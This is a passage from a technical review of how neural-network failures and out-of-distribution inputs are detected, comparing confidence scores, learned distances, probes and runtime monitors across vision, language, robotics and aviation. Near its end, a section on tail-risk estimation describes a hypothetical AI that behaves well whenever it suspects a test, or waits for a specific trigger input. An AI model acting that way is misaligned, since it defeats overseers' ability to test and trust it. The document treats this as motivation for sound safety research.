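where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes, because they make different mistakes, while an input's OOD status depends only on the data and the task. OOD status is also harder to define. At the mildest brightening, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, and it isn't clear whether those pictures should count as OOD.

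They then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew where each test image came from. The test covered two networks and 27 pairings of a familiar data set with an OOD set. Some OOD sets contained new classes, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and some contained images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail.

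With new classes, every alarm from the perfect detector marked a real error, because none of the labels available to the networks was correct. The detector still caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar pictures. With altered pictures and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The accuracy figures for the brightened pictures show how this happens. Suppose a system receives equal numbers of original and brightened pictures, and a perfect OOD detector flags every brightened one:

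| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened pictures | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms that are errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five alarms are for pictures that the network classified correctly. The detector recognises brightened pictures perfectly at every level of brightening. It looks better as the brightening gets more severe because the network misclassifies more of the pictures.

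The same problem affects comparisons between detectors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed when the goal was to catch errors instead of out-of-distribution inputs. They also found a way to improve distance-like methods slightly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and these pictures tended to be outliers in its representation space. Removing such misclassified pictures from a simple monitor's reference set raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that flagged actual errors stayed at 68%.

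### Competing with softmax confidence

A learned distance could still be useful if it ranked errors well, regardless of what it indicates about familiarity. Two benchmarks tested this directly by comparing how well various scores separate a classifier's errors from its correct answers.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, graded scores by the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over every possible cutoff. Suppose a model gets one of four answers wrong, and the wrong answer has the second-lowest confidence. The error rates for keeping the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong answer had the lowest confidence, the average would be 0.0625, so a lower average is better. The table gives some of these averages for one kind of vision transformer, multiplied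 by 1,000.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in broad classes) | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, unfamiliar subclasses | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted pictures | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers), unfamiliar digits | 147 | 124 |

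Softmax confidence beat Mahalanobis distance in all 12 tests where the correct label was one of the network's classes. The gap was especially large for unfamiliar subclasses in CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that a new kind of animal can get a high distance score and still receive the right broad label. With entirely new classes, Mahalanobis distance did better in most tests, including the one with unfamiliar digits. But in those tests Jaeger and colleagues left out the network's mistakes on familiar images, which an out-of-distribution score would tend to miss.

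Rounding may have made distances look better in other work. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so many values very close to 1 are rounded to exactly 1 and their order is lost. With the usual 32-bit numbers, the softmax score on ordinary BREEDS images was 4.56 (lower is better), almost the same as the 4.71 for Mahalanobis distance. With 64-bit numbers, the softmax score was 1.89.

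Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six medical data sets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None consistently beat softmax confidence. One of them, TrustScore, divides the learned distance between an input and the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. Distances of 6 and 2 give a score of 3, and so do distances of 60 and 20, although the second input is ten times farther from the data. TrustScore therefore measures how clearly an input belongs to one class, not how unusual it is. It did well on some data sets but much worse on pneumonia X-rays and kidney cells, where the classes were less clearly separated in the representation space.

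Softmax confidence is also an imperfect failure detector. It separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC above 0.75 on every medical data set, but at a threshold that rejected 20% of correct answers, it missed a large share of the errors on most of those data sets. Both benchmarks are also limited to image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Still, a poor OOD detector can be a comparatively good failure detector. Softmax confidence failed to flag two thirds of the OOD images in the tests by Li and colleagues, yet it was the hardest score to beat at finding errors.

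### Distances between whole data sets

A distance that cannot pick out individual errors might still predict a model's overall accuracy on a new batch of inputs, much as average distance tracked performance across test sets in the macaque study. A common choice for this is the Fréchet distance, which fits a normal distribution to the representations of each data set and compares the two. In one dimension its square is

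(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set.

The Fréchet distance does not depend on where the boundaries between classes lie. Suppose two equally common classes have means at −2 and 2 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the network separates them at 0. It classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly. Moving every input by 3 along either this axis or a perpendicular one gives a Fréchet distance of 3 from the original set. Accuracy stays at 97.7% after the perpendicular move but falls to about 58% after the move along the first axis, because most of one class crosses the boundary.

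A real network's accuracy can also fall sharply while the measured distance from its training data barely changes. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested a network on versions of CIFAR-10 with different kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Between two versions, the Fréchet distance from the training data rose only from 223.36 to 224.04, while accuracy dropped from 61.06% to 46.99%. Between another pair, maximum mean discrepancy, a different measure of how far apart data sets are, rose only from 87.63 to 88.35, while accuracy fell from 66.53% to 47.73%.

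But these pairs were chosen to make the point. Across all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between Fréchet distance and error averaged 0.970 for three networks. On TinyImageNet, a larger data set, it was 0.976, compared with 0.920 for average confidence. The distance ranks corrupted data sets well, even though two sets at nearly the same distance can differ by 14 points in accuracy. Xie and colleagues got higher correlations, 0.990 and 0.987, by grouping the test images by predicted class and measuring how far apart the groups' centres were. That is also a learned distance, but it doesn't use the training data as a reference set.

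Corruptions such as blur and noise may make these methods look more accurate than they are, because each gets worse in a regular way as its severity increases. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, ran a harder test with ImageNet networks. They fitted a line relating each distance to the loss in accuracy on one group of artificial corruptions, then used it to predict accuracy on other data sets. On new kinds of corruption, predictions from Fréchet distance were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, which tied for the best result.

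On natural changes, such as sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs, Fréchet distance gave a worse estimate of the network's accuracy than the network's average confidence did. Average confidence was off by 9.2 points. The best method used the drop in average confidence between ordinary images and new ones, and was off by 5.0 points. So the relation between distance and accuracy depends on the kind of change, and a line fitted to blur and noise may not hold for sketches.

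All the methods did badly on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that researchers chose because a classifier got them wrong. Estimates based on the drop in confidence were off by 38.9 points and those based on average confidence by 47.6. Estimates based on Fréchet distance were worse than both.

### An alarm that need not predict errors

A defender of OOD detection can accept all this and claim only that an OOD alarm marks inputs to which a system's test results do not apply. The system might handle those inputs well, but nobody has evidence that it does. Similarly, a steel plate may be sound at a temperature at which nobody has measured its toughness, but the calculation no longer justifies using it. On this view, a false alarm on a bright cat is an acceptable consequence of caution, and the frog classified as a ship is one of the errors that testing already counted.

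This is a good reply for inputs that the system cannot get right, such as new classes, where every correct alarm prevents an error. It also fits the way safety cases use test results. But it depends on the alarm detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Li and colleagues found that these scores do that poorly.

Suppose a system fails on 1% of familiar inputs, 5% of its inputs are unfamiliar, and it could fail on all of the unfamiliar ones. Without an alarm, the worst-case failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5% ≈ 6%. A perfect alarm would reduce the rate among accepted inputs to 1%. An alarm that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, the average for softmax confidence, would reduce it only to about 4.5%, while rejecting about 6% of all inputs.

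Setting the threshold is also difficult when the threat is unknown. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues tuned 24 monitors against nine kinds of threat, including new classes, altered pictures and attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the same threat that the monitor later faced. When that threat was missing, tuning on familiar data alone worked as well as adding a mixture of other threats, or better. But an alarm meant to show where testing falls short is most needed for threats that nobody anticipated.

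The claim also requires someone to decide which differences make test results inapplicable. Almost every new input differs from the training data in some way, and people usually want a model to handle most of those differences. Training a network to flag more inputs can make it handle them less well. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

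Finally, a failure rate measured on familiar inputs is a poor guide to how often a system will fail under attack. An attacker who finds the frog classified as a ship can send it every time, and even a perfect OOD detector will let it through.

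## The case for measuring failure directly

In a learned distance, irrelevant variation can mask the differences that matter, as Li and colleagues found with unfamiliar images. Some researchers therefore keep the learned representation but stop measuring distance from normal data. Instead, they collect examples of failure and use them to train a probe to learn which directions in the representation matter.

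Suppose a system's representations have two coordinates. Tests have found successes at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and failures at (2, 0) and (2, 4), so the first coordinate matters and the second, which might reflect writing style, does not. A probe trained on these four points would use the first coordinate and predict failure above 1. Two new inputs arrive:

| New input | Outcome | Distance to nearest success | Distance to nearest failure | Difference | Probe's score |
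| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 10) | success | 6 | 6.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1.6, 0) | failure | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Distance to the successes puts the inputs in the wrong order, because the safe input is almost four times as far from them. Subtracting the distance to the failures corrects the order, but the safe input's margin is small because both distances are large and nearly equal far from the data. The probe's score stays at 0 however far an input moves along the second coordinate.

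### The margin and its limit

Every classifier has a direction that matters by construction, which is the one that changes its answer. The margin measures how much room is left in that direction, and it needs no examples of failure. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a simple rule for logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. A change to the input can alter the answer only if

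margin ≤ √2 × (Euclidean distance that the logits move).

If a picture's logits are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", the margin is 2. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 1 and raises "dog" by 1, which moves the logits by √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Any smaller change leaves the answer the same.

Like a crack's length, the margin has a known limit, in this case zero. The answer changes when the margin reaches zero, but not necessarily from right to wrong. If the answer is already wrong, a large margin only means that it will probably stay wrong. Kalita and Singh found many such stable mistakes on a set of retinal scans.

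They also tested whether an answer's stability under small disturbances reveals errors that confidence misses. They mildly altered each picture in six ways, including rotating, brightening and blurring it, and scored how steady the label and the confidence remained. On clean pictures, this detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of models and needed many times the compute. Among pictures with the same margin, the distance the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. The method was more useful for distinguishing adversarially attacked pictures from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, though far fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

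### Predicting which rewrites cause errors

Displacement helps more in judging whether a particular change will make an answer wrong than in judging whether the answer is wrong. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, using two language models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and paired each with six published rewrites. The six families are checklist, compound, it-cleft, wh-cleft, red herring and stress. An it-cleft, for example, turns "the nurse called the doctor" into "it was the nurse who called the doctor".

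They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form, and counted a failure when a rewrite led to a wrong answer. Qwen failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites and Gemma on 185 of 2,568. Three numbers went into the prediction:

- the margin on the original question;
- the displacement, which is the Euclidean distance between the representations of the original and the rewrite at one layer;
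- the local gain, which is the same distance a few layers later divided by the displacement. If the two representations are 10 apart at first and then 13 apart, the gain is 1.3.

To test the prediction, they left out one family of rewrites and a fifth of the questions, fitted the score on the rest, and applied it to the left-out questions in the left-out family. Averaged over the six families, the margin alone gave an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen and 0.787 for Gemma. Adding displacement and gain raised these to 0.953 and 0.910. With all three measures, Qwen's AUROC was between 0.945 and 0.959 for every family, so no single family explains its high average.

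The margin is the same for every rewrite of a question, so comparing those rewrites shows how much displacement and gain contribute. For 92 questions, Qwen got some rewrites right and others wrong. In pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question, the failed one had the larger displacement 68% of the time and the larger gain 78% of the time. Displacement, the distance from the original, is therefore informative about failure, but less so than gain, which reflects what the network does with that difference.

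There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. Hu and colleagues chose the layers that predicted best on the same questions. Qwen's AUROC was 0.877 when they measured the gain up to layer 48, 0.953 at layer 54 and 0.916 at layer 56, so the headline figure is the best result from that search. They then applied the fitted score to rewrites of ReClor, a set of logical reading questions. There, Qwen's margin alone had an AUROC of 0.956, higher than the combined score's 0.926, and the combined score predicted an average failure rate of 10% when the actual rate was 2.5%. With only 15 failures, the difference in AUROC could easily be chance, but the overestimate of risk is harder to explain that way.

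The score also requires the original question, its right answer, and a run of the rewrite through 54 of Qwen's 64 layers. Anyone who has all that could run the last ten layers and see whether the answer changed. The result is therefore more useful as evidence about why rewrites fail than as a design for a monitor.

One of their experiments supports the idea that direction matters more than distance. For 72 failed rewrites, they moved Qwen's representation at layer 54 halfway back towards its representation of the original question, which corrected 51% of the answers. Random moves of the same size corrected 3%. But each move relied on the original version of that particular question, and the right direction may differ from one input to the next. In a later test on ReClor, they put the answer options in four different orders. Of 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order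 and none in all four. If the direction of failure depends on details such as answer order, a simple probe with one fixed direction will miss some failures.

### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

A robot monitor has to work without a matching original, but robot failures are common and easy to see on video. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In their largest simulated data set, GR00T failed in 1,258 of 2,180 episodes. They used a Gemini model to mark when each failure began in the videos, which cost about one cent per failed episode.

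Their probe is a small recurrent network that reads the robot model's representations step by step. They compared it with three learned distances that also used the failure labels. Each scored a step by its distance to successful training steps minus its distance to failed ones. The first used Mahalanobis distance, the second the average distance to the nearest neighbours, and the third the distance to the nearest of a few cluster centres.

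The results below show the percentage of failures each method caught before or as they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect method would score 100, and random alarms would score at most 20. The first figure in each cell is for new episodes of tasks used in training, and the second is for tasks left out of training.

| Test and what it left out | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Clustering | Trained probe |
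| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-10 with π0.5, 3 of 10 tasks | 85.7 / 40.2 | 73.1 / 24.2 | 35.7 / 12.9 | 75.1 / 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10 with GR00T, 3 of 10 tasks | 70.7 / 29.2 | 56.0 / 23.1 | 44.5 / 20.0 | 70.5 / 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, 43 of 218 tasks | 69.6 / 30.6 | 70.5 / 28.5 | 31.7 / 25.0 | 67.9 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, 56 tasks with new combinations of skill, object and position | 64.4 / 22.3 | 65.4 / 19.7 | 35.3 / 32.5 | 67.0 / 47.0 |
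| LIBERO-X, one whole skill, such as stacking | 71.2 / 15.9 | 68.5 / 19.0 | 37.8 / 20.7 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| Real robot arm, 1 of 8 tasks | 43.0 / 19.6 | 45.1 / 8.3 | 24.0 / 19.4 | 47.6 / 25.8 |

Mahalanobis distance beat the probe in four of the six tests on familiar tasks, although usually by a small margin. On unfamiliar tasks, the probe beat all three distances every time. Its lead is small compared with the variation between runs for π0.5 and the real arm, but clear for new skills, where Mahalanobis distance's score fell from 71.2 to 15.9. This is probably because the distances partly measure which known task an episode resembles, which helps little when the task is new.

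The probe's score also dropped a lot on new skills, from 67.8 to 39.0. Much of its lead there comes from how Podolinsky and colleagues labelled the data. They trained it only on the steps leading up to a failure, so that it would learn the warning signs and not the aftermath. When they labelled every step of a failed episode as a failure, the same probe scored 21.6 on new skills, about the same as clustering.

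They also looked for alarm thresholds that would keep both false alarms and missed failures within set limits. On familiar tasks, every threshold that passed their statistical test stayed within the false-alarm limit. On unfamiliar tasks, this held in only 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the limit.

### Checking that a landing system sees the runway

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning that calls for monitoring a system's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. Engineers have methods for monitoring inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik et al., 2026) proposes a method for monitoring the internal representation.

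Their network finds the corners of a runway in a picture taken during the approach. They broke its representations down into 512 recurring directions, with about eight active in any one part of a picture. The pictures came from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery. They took directions that were active about equally often in all four to represent content, such as runway markings, and the rest to represent style, such as the colours of one simulator. The network's final step put 82% of its weight on the content directions.

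The monitor checks whether a picture contains enough of the features the network relies on. It rejects a picture by default, and each feature it finds can only count towards acceptance. It separated pictures with a runway from pictures without one at an AUROC of 0.96, using 34 of the 512 directions. An engineer can also see which features were missing, which a Mahalanobis distance doesn't show.

However, the test was easier than the task the monitor would face in use. Valentin and colleagues made the images that the monitor should reject by cropping out all four corners of the runway, so it had to detect that the runway was missing rather than that the network had located it badly. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its average was 4.4 because it did badly on some runways that were partly hidden or cut off. Errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off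 by hundreds of metres, yet the test counted images with such errors as ones the monitor should accept.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, graded monitors against a network's actual errors on a similar task. The network, which drew a box around the runway, was wrong on 20.2% of ordinary test images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation or detail. The third checked whether the network's internal features stayed within the ranges found in correct detections.

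| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The internal monitor caught about as many errors as the others with less than half the false alarms. It did much worse on corrupted images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The monitor of image statistics caught every error, but only because it rejected every image.

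### Failures without examples

In the two-dimensional example, suppose an input at (0, −10) fails for a reason not yet seen in testing. The probe gives it a score of 0, the same as for the safest inputs. The difference between its distances to the nearest success and the nearest failure is 10 − 10.2 = −0.2, which also suggests that it is safe. Only its distance from the successes, which is 10, suggests a risk. A probe learns to ignore differences that were harmless in its training examples, and it will still ignore them if they turn out to cause failures.

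This applies to any measure fitted to known failures, including probes for false statements and directions fitted to misaligned behaviour. Engineers could run a plain distance alarm alongside the probe, but in the landing results, the false alarms of several monitors added up quickly.

Labels are also hard to get when failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues' robot failed in more than half of its episodes, but if a language model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million conversations. For large aircraft, the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

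The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of such failures without finding an input that causes one. Part of the motivation is that an AI system might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects a test, so testers would almost never see it fail. People specify a distribution of inputs and a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise. If the detector is also a neural network, it and the AI system form one chain of layers. The method approximates the distribution of activations at the first layer, for instance as a normal distribution. It then approximates the distribution at each later layer in turn, and the last one gives an estimate of the probability that the detector outputs 1.

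Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when an action's representation is too large in 20 directions at once, and it is too large in each direction 1% of the time. The probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ if these events are independent, but 1/100 if they always occur together. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the method tracks correlations between activations, and the Center acknowledges that working layer by layer loses some of them. In its example, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two results agree. They always do, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

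When the Center made the proposal, it had not yet beaten importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare event and then corrects the estimate for having searched. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with the Center's approach of extrapolating from activations. They used small language models, and the rare event was the model choosing a particular token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than plain random sampling.

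The ranking of methods is less settled for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, looked at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the best existing method based on activations tended to overestimate. They propose reaching the rare event in stages, each a little closer to the target token than the last. If a tenth of the activations at each stage reach the next, six stages give a probability of 10⁻⁶. This approach uses nearness to failure inside the representation space, and it needs no examples because the target token defines the failure. It beat the best existing method in one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in a two-layer model. But when they penalised underestimates heavily, the existing method, which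 tended to overestimate, could score better.

The Alignment Research Center has since narrowed its goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan to predict a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. With four hidden layers of 256 units, their method was more accurate than sampling for the same compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the Center acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method must handle trained networks before it is of practical use.

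Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give one probability for a distribution of inputs, so an operator could not use it to judge whether the next prompt is dangerous. It would also depend on choosing the right distribution. The Center describes a system that waits for one particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. Testers who cannot produce that input will leave it out of their distribution, so their estimate of the risk can be close to zero even though the system is certain to fail when the input arrives.

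## Whether the ranking depends on the choice of coordinates

A measure of nearness to failure should rank inputs the same way in any coordinates, just as cracks rank the same by length in inches or millimetres. Supporters of learned distances treat a network's coordinates as a meaningful scale. Critics reply that the same inputs, and even the same network, can be written in many equivalent coordinates, and that the rankings can differ between them.

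### One set of cubes, two rankings

Imagine a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm. The side lengths have density p(x) = 2x, so bigger cubes are more common. The density is 0.2 at a side of 0.1 cm and 1.8 at 0.9 cm, and a detector that flags low densities would pick the small cube as the unusual one. Now the factory records volumes, y = x³, instead of sides. To get the density of volumes, we divide the old density by the rate at which volume grows with side length, 3x²:

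2x / 3x² = 2/(3x).

The density is now about 6.7 for the small cube and 0.74 for the large one, so their ranking has reversed. The same happens for every other pair of cubes.

The probabilities have not changed: a cube has a 2% chance of a side between 0.05 and 0.15 cm, and an 18% chance of one between 0.85 and 0.95 cm. But density is probability per unit of the recorded quantity, and the smaller cubes' volumes span only about 0.003 cubic centimetres, while the larger ones' span about 0.24, so the smaller cubes have a higher density. If the factory recorded the area of a face, x², the density would be 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and no cube would look unusual.

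Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. Their principle is that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates should not affect which inputs count as anomalies, because it loses no information. They then prove that density violates the principle badly:

- Some change of coordinates flattens any density, as face area does for the cubes.
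- For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. A suitable choice can therefore put the inputs in any order.
- In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Forcing a representation to follow a standard bell curve, as some models do, therefore doesn't settle which inputs are unusual.

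The proofs assume continuous inputs and a density that is positive throughout a region without holes or dents. These assumptions fit most embedding spaces reasonably well, but not text itself, which is discrete, so renaming a text does not change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh point out that text has a similar problem, because choices such as how to split it into tokens determine what counts as a separate outcome. If a model can phrase an answer in five equally likely ways, each phrasing gets only a fifth of the answer's probability.

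Two ordinary choices of coordinates can give different rankings, even when neither was picked to fool a detector. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, described simulated collisions from the Large Hadron Collider by the masses of their two main jets, which are sprays of particles. Physicists often take logarithms of these masses because they cover a wide range. The researchers estimated the density with and without the logarithms, and each time flagged the 1% of collisions with the lowest density. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events.

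A linear change, such as inches to millimetres, multiplies every density by the same factor and keeps the order. Taking logarithms doesn't.

Ratios of densities avoid the problem, because both densities change by the same factor when the coordinates change. If a second factory makes cubes with uniformly distributed side lengths, the ratio of the two factories' densities is 0.2 for the small cube and 1.8 for the large one, whether the factories record sides or volumes. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a sample containing new particles from one without them, which amounts to learning such a ratio, and it performed equally well in all the coordinates they tried. But someone has to choose the second distribution, which means guessing what anomalies look like. Researchers who train a probe on labelled failures make this choice explicitly.

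### One network, two nearest neighbours

Rankings by distance also depend on the choice of coordinates. If a new input is at (0, 0) and two known inputs are at (3, 0) and (0, 4), the nearest neighbour is the one at (3, 0). Doubling the first coordinate moves that input to (6, 0), so the one at (0, 4) becomes the nearest.

Anyone can double one coordinate of a real network's representation and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it without changing any output. No test of the network's behaviour could distinguish the two versions, yet an input's nearest neighbour may differ between them. Training often penalises large weights, which favours some versions over others, but that penalty has nothing to do with failure.

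Mahalanobis distance survives this change if we refit it. When a matrix A transforms the representations, the covariance S becomes ASAᵀ, and the distance stays the same:

(A(z − μ))ᵀ (ASAᵀ)⁻¹ A(z − μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

Any reversible linear change cancels in this way, but a nonlinear one generally does not. Suppose a reference group's values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value −2 is at distance 2, and 1.5 is at distance 1.5. If we replace every value v with eᵛ, the group's mean becomes 1.65 and its standard deviation 2.16. The two distances become 0.70 and 1.31, so their order reverses.

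Moving to another layer is also a nonlinear change, and it can lose information. The choice of layer clearly mattered in the atom simulations by Lysogorskiy and colleagues.

The results from chemistry can still hold, because researchers there fixed a layer and a distance, then compared the distance with actual errors. That comparison justifies using the distance, even if the coordinates were arbitrary. But researchers have to repeat it for each new network or layer, whereas an inspector who changes from inches to millimetres doesn't have to break more plates to retest the measurement.

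### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

The theory matters more because densities can fail badly even in the coordinates people normally use, which for pictures are pixel values. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found such failures. They trained Glow, a network that assigns a density to each picture, on one kind of picture and tested it on another. The table gives the average surprise in bits per pixel value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

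| Training data | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. Glow's density for a typical house number is therefore around 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a typical new CIFAR-10 picture, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. The same error occurred with two other kinds of model. A Glow model trained on house numbers, however, correctly gives CIFAR-10 pictures lower likelihoods.

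Glow converts each picture into a point in another space. Its likelihood combines the density of that point with a factor for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around it, the same kind of factor as the 3x² for the cubes. House numbers came out as more likely than CIFAR-10 even when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version in which this factor was the same for every picture. The change of coordinates had at first seemed to be the cause, because in the original version the density of the converted points was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, and the stretching factor more than made up the difference.

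Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer another explanation. If a model P scores data from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood is

−KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly P fits Q, and H is the entropy, which measures how varied Q's data are. Data that fit the model worse can still score higher if they are less varied. Pictures of house numbers, for example, are simpler than pictures of animals and vehicles.

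The effect also occurs with coin flips, which have no continuous coordinates. Suppose the familiar data are sequences of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the model assigns the correct probabilities. A typical sequence has about 10 tails and a surprise of 46.9 bits. A broken coin that always lands heads produces a sequence with a surprise of only 15.2 bits. That sequence is more likely than any other single sequence, but the familiar coin produces it less than once in 30,000 tries. A language model's likelihoods can mislead in the same way, because very repetitive text is easy to predict.

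Likelihood ratios cancel the entropy term, but they still depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is a fair coin, the all-heads sequence favours the familiar coin by 84.8 bits and a typical sequence favours it by only 53.1, so the anomaly wrongly looks more familiar than the typical sequence. A reference coin that lands heads 99% of the time gives the correct order, with −13.8 bits for the all-heads sequence and 20.8 for the typical one. But someone would choose that reference only if they already suspected that the anomaly had too many heads.

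Entropy probably explains only part of the result for the pictures. If house numbers never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, however simple they are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor model fit may therefore be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two distributions are fully separate, because even slight random noise in the pixels would make them overlap.

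### What typicality tests repaired

The all-heads sequence is likely but not typical, and the gap between likely and typical grows with the number of dimensions. A standard normal distribution is densest at its centre, the mode, but in 1,000 dimensions about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre, close to √1000 ≈ 31.6. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times higher than at that distance, but the region near the centre has so little volume that samples practically never land there. The region where samples do land is called the typical set.

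This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a test for batches of pictures. They compare a batch's average surprise with the average for the training data, and flag the batch if the gap is larger than nearly all the gaps for batches of known-good pictures. In the coin example, the test would flag 15.2 bits because it is far below 46.9.

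The test repaired the best-known failure. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of familiar batches. Other cases remained difficult:

- With the same model, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has many more classes of animals and objects.
- With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 2% of batches of two CIFAR-10 pictures and 74% of batches of 25.
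- With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average surprise for CIFAR pictures was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was, so no threshold could work.

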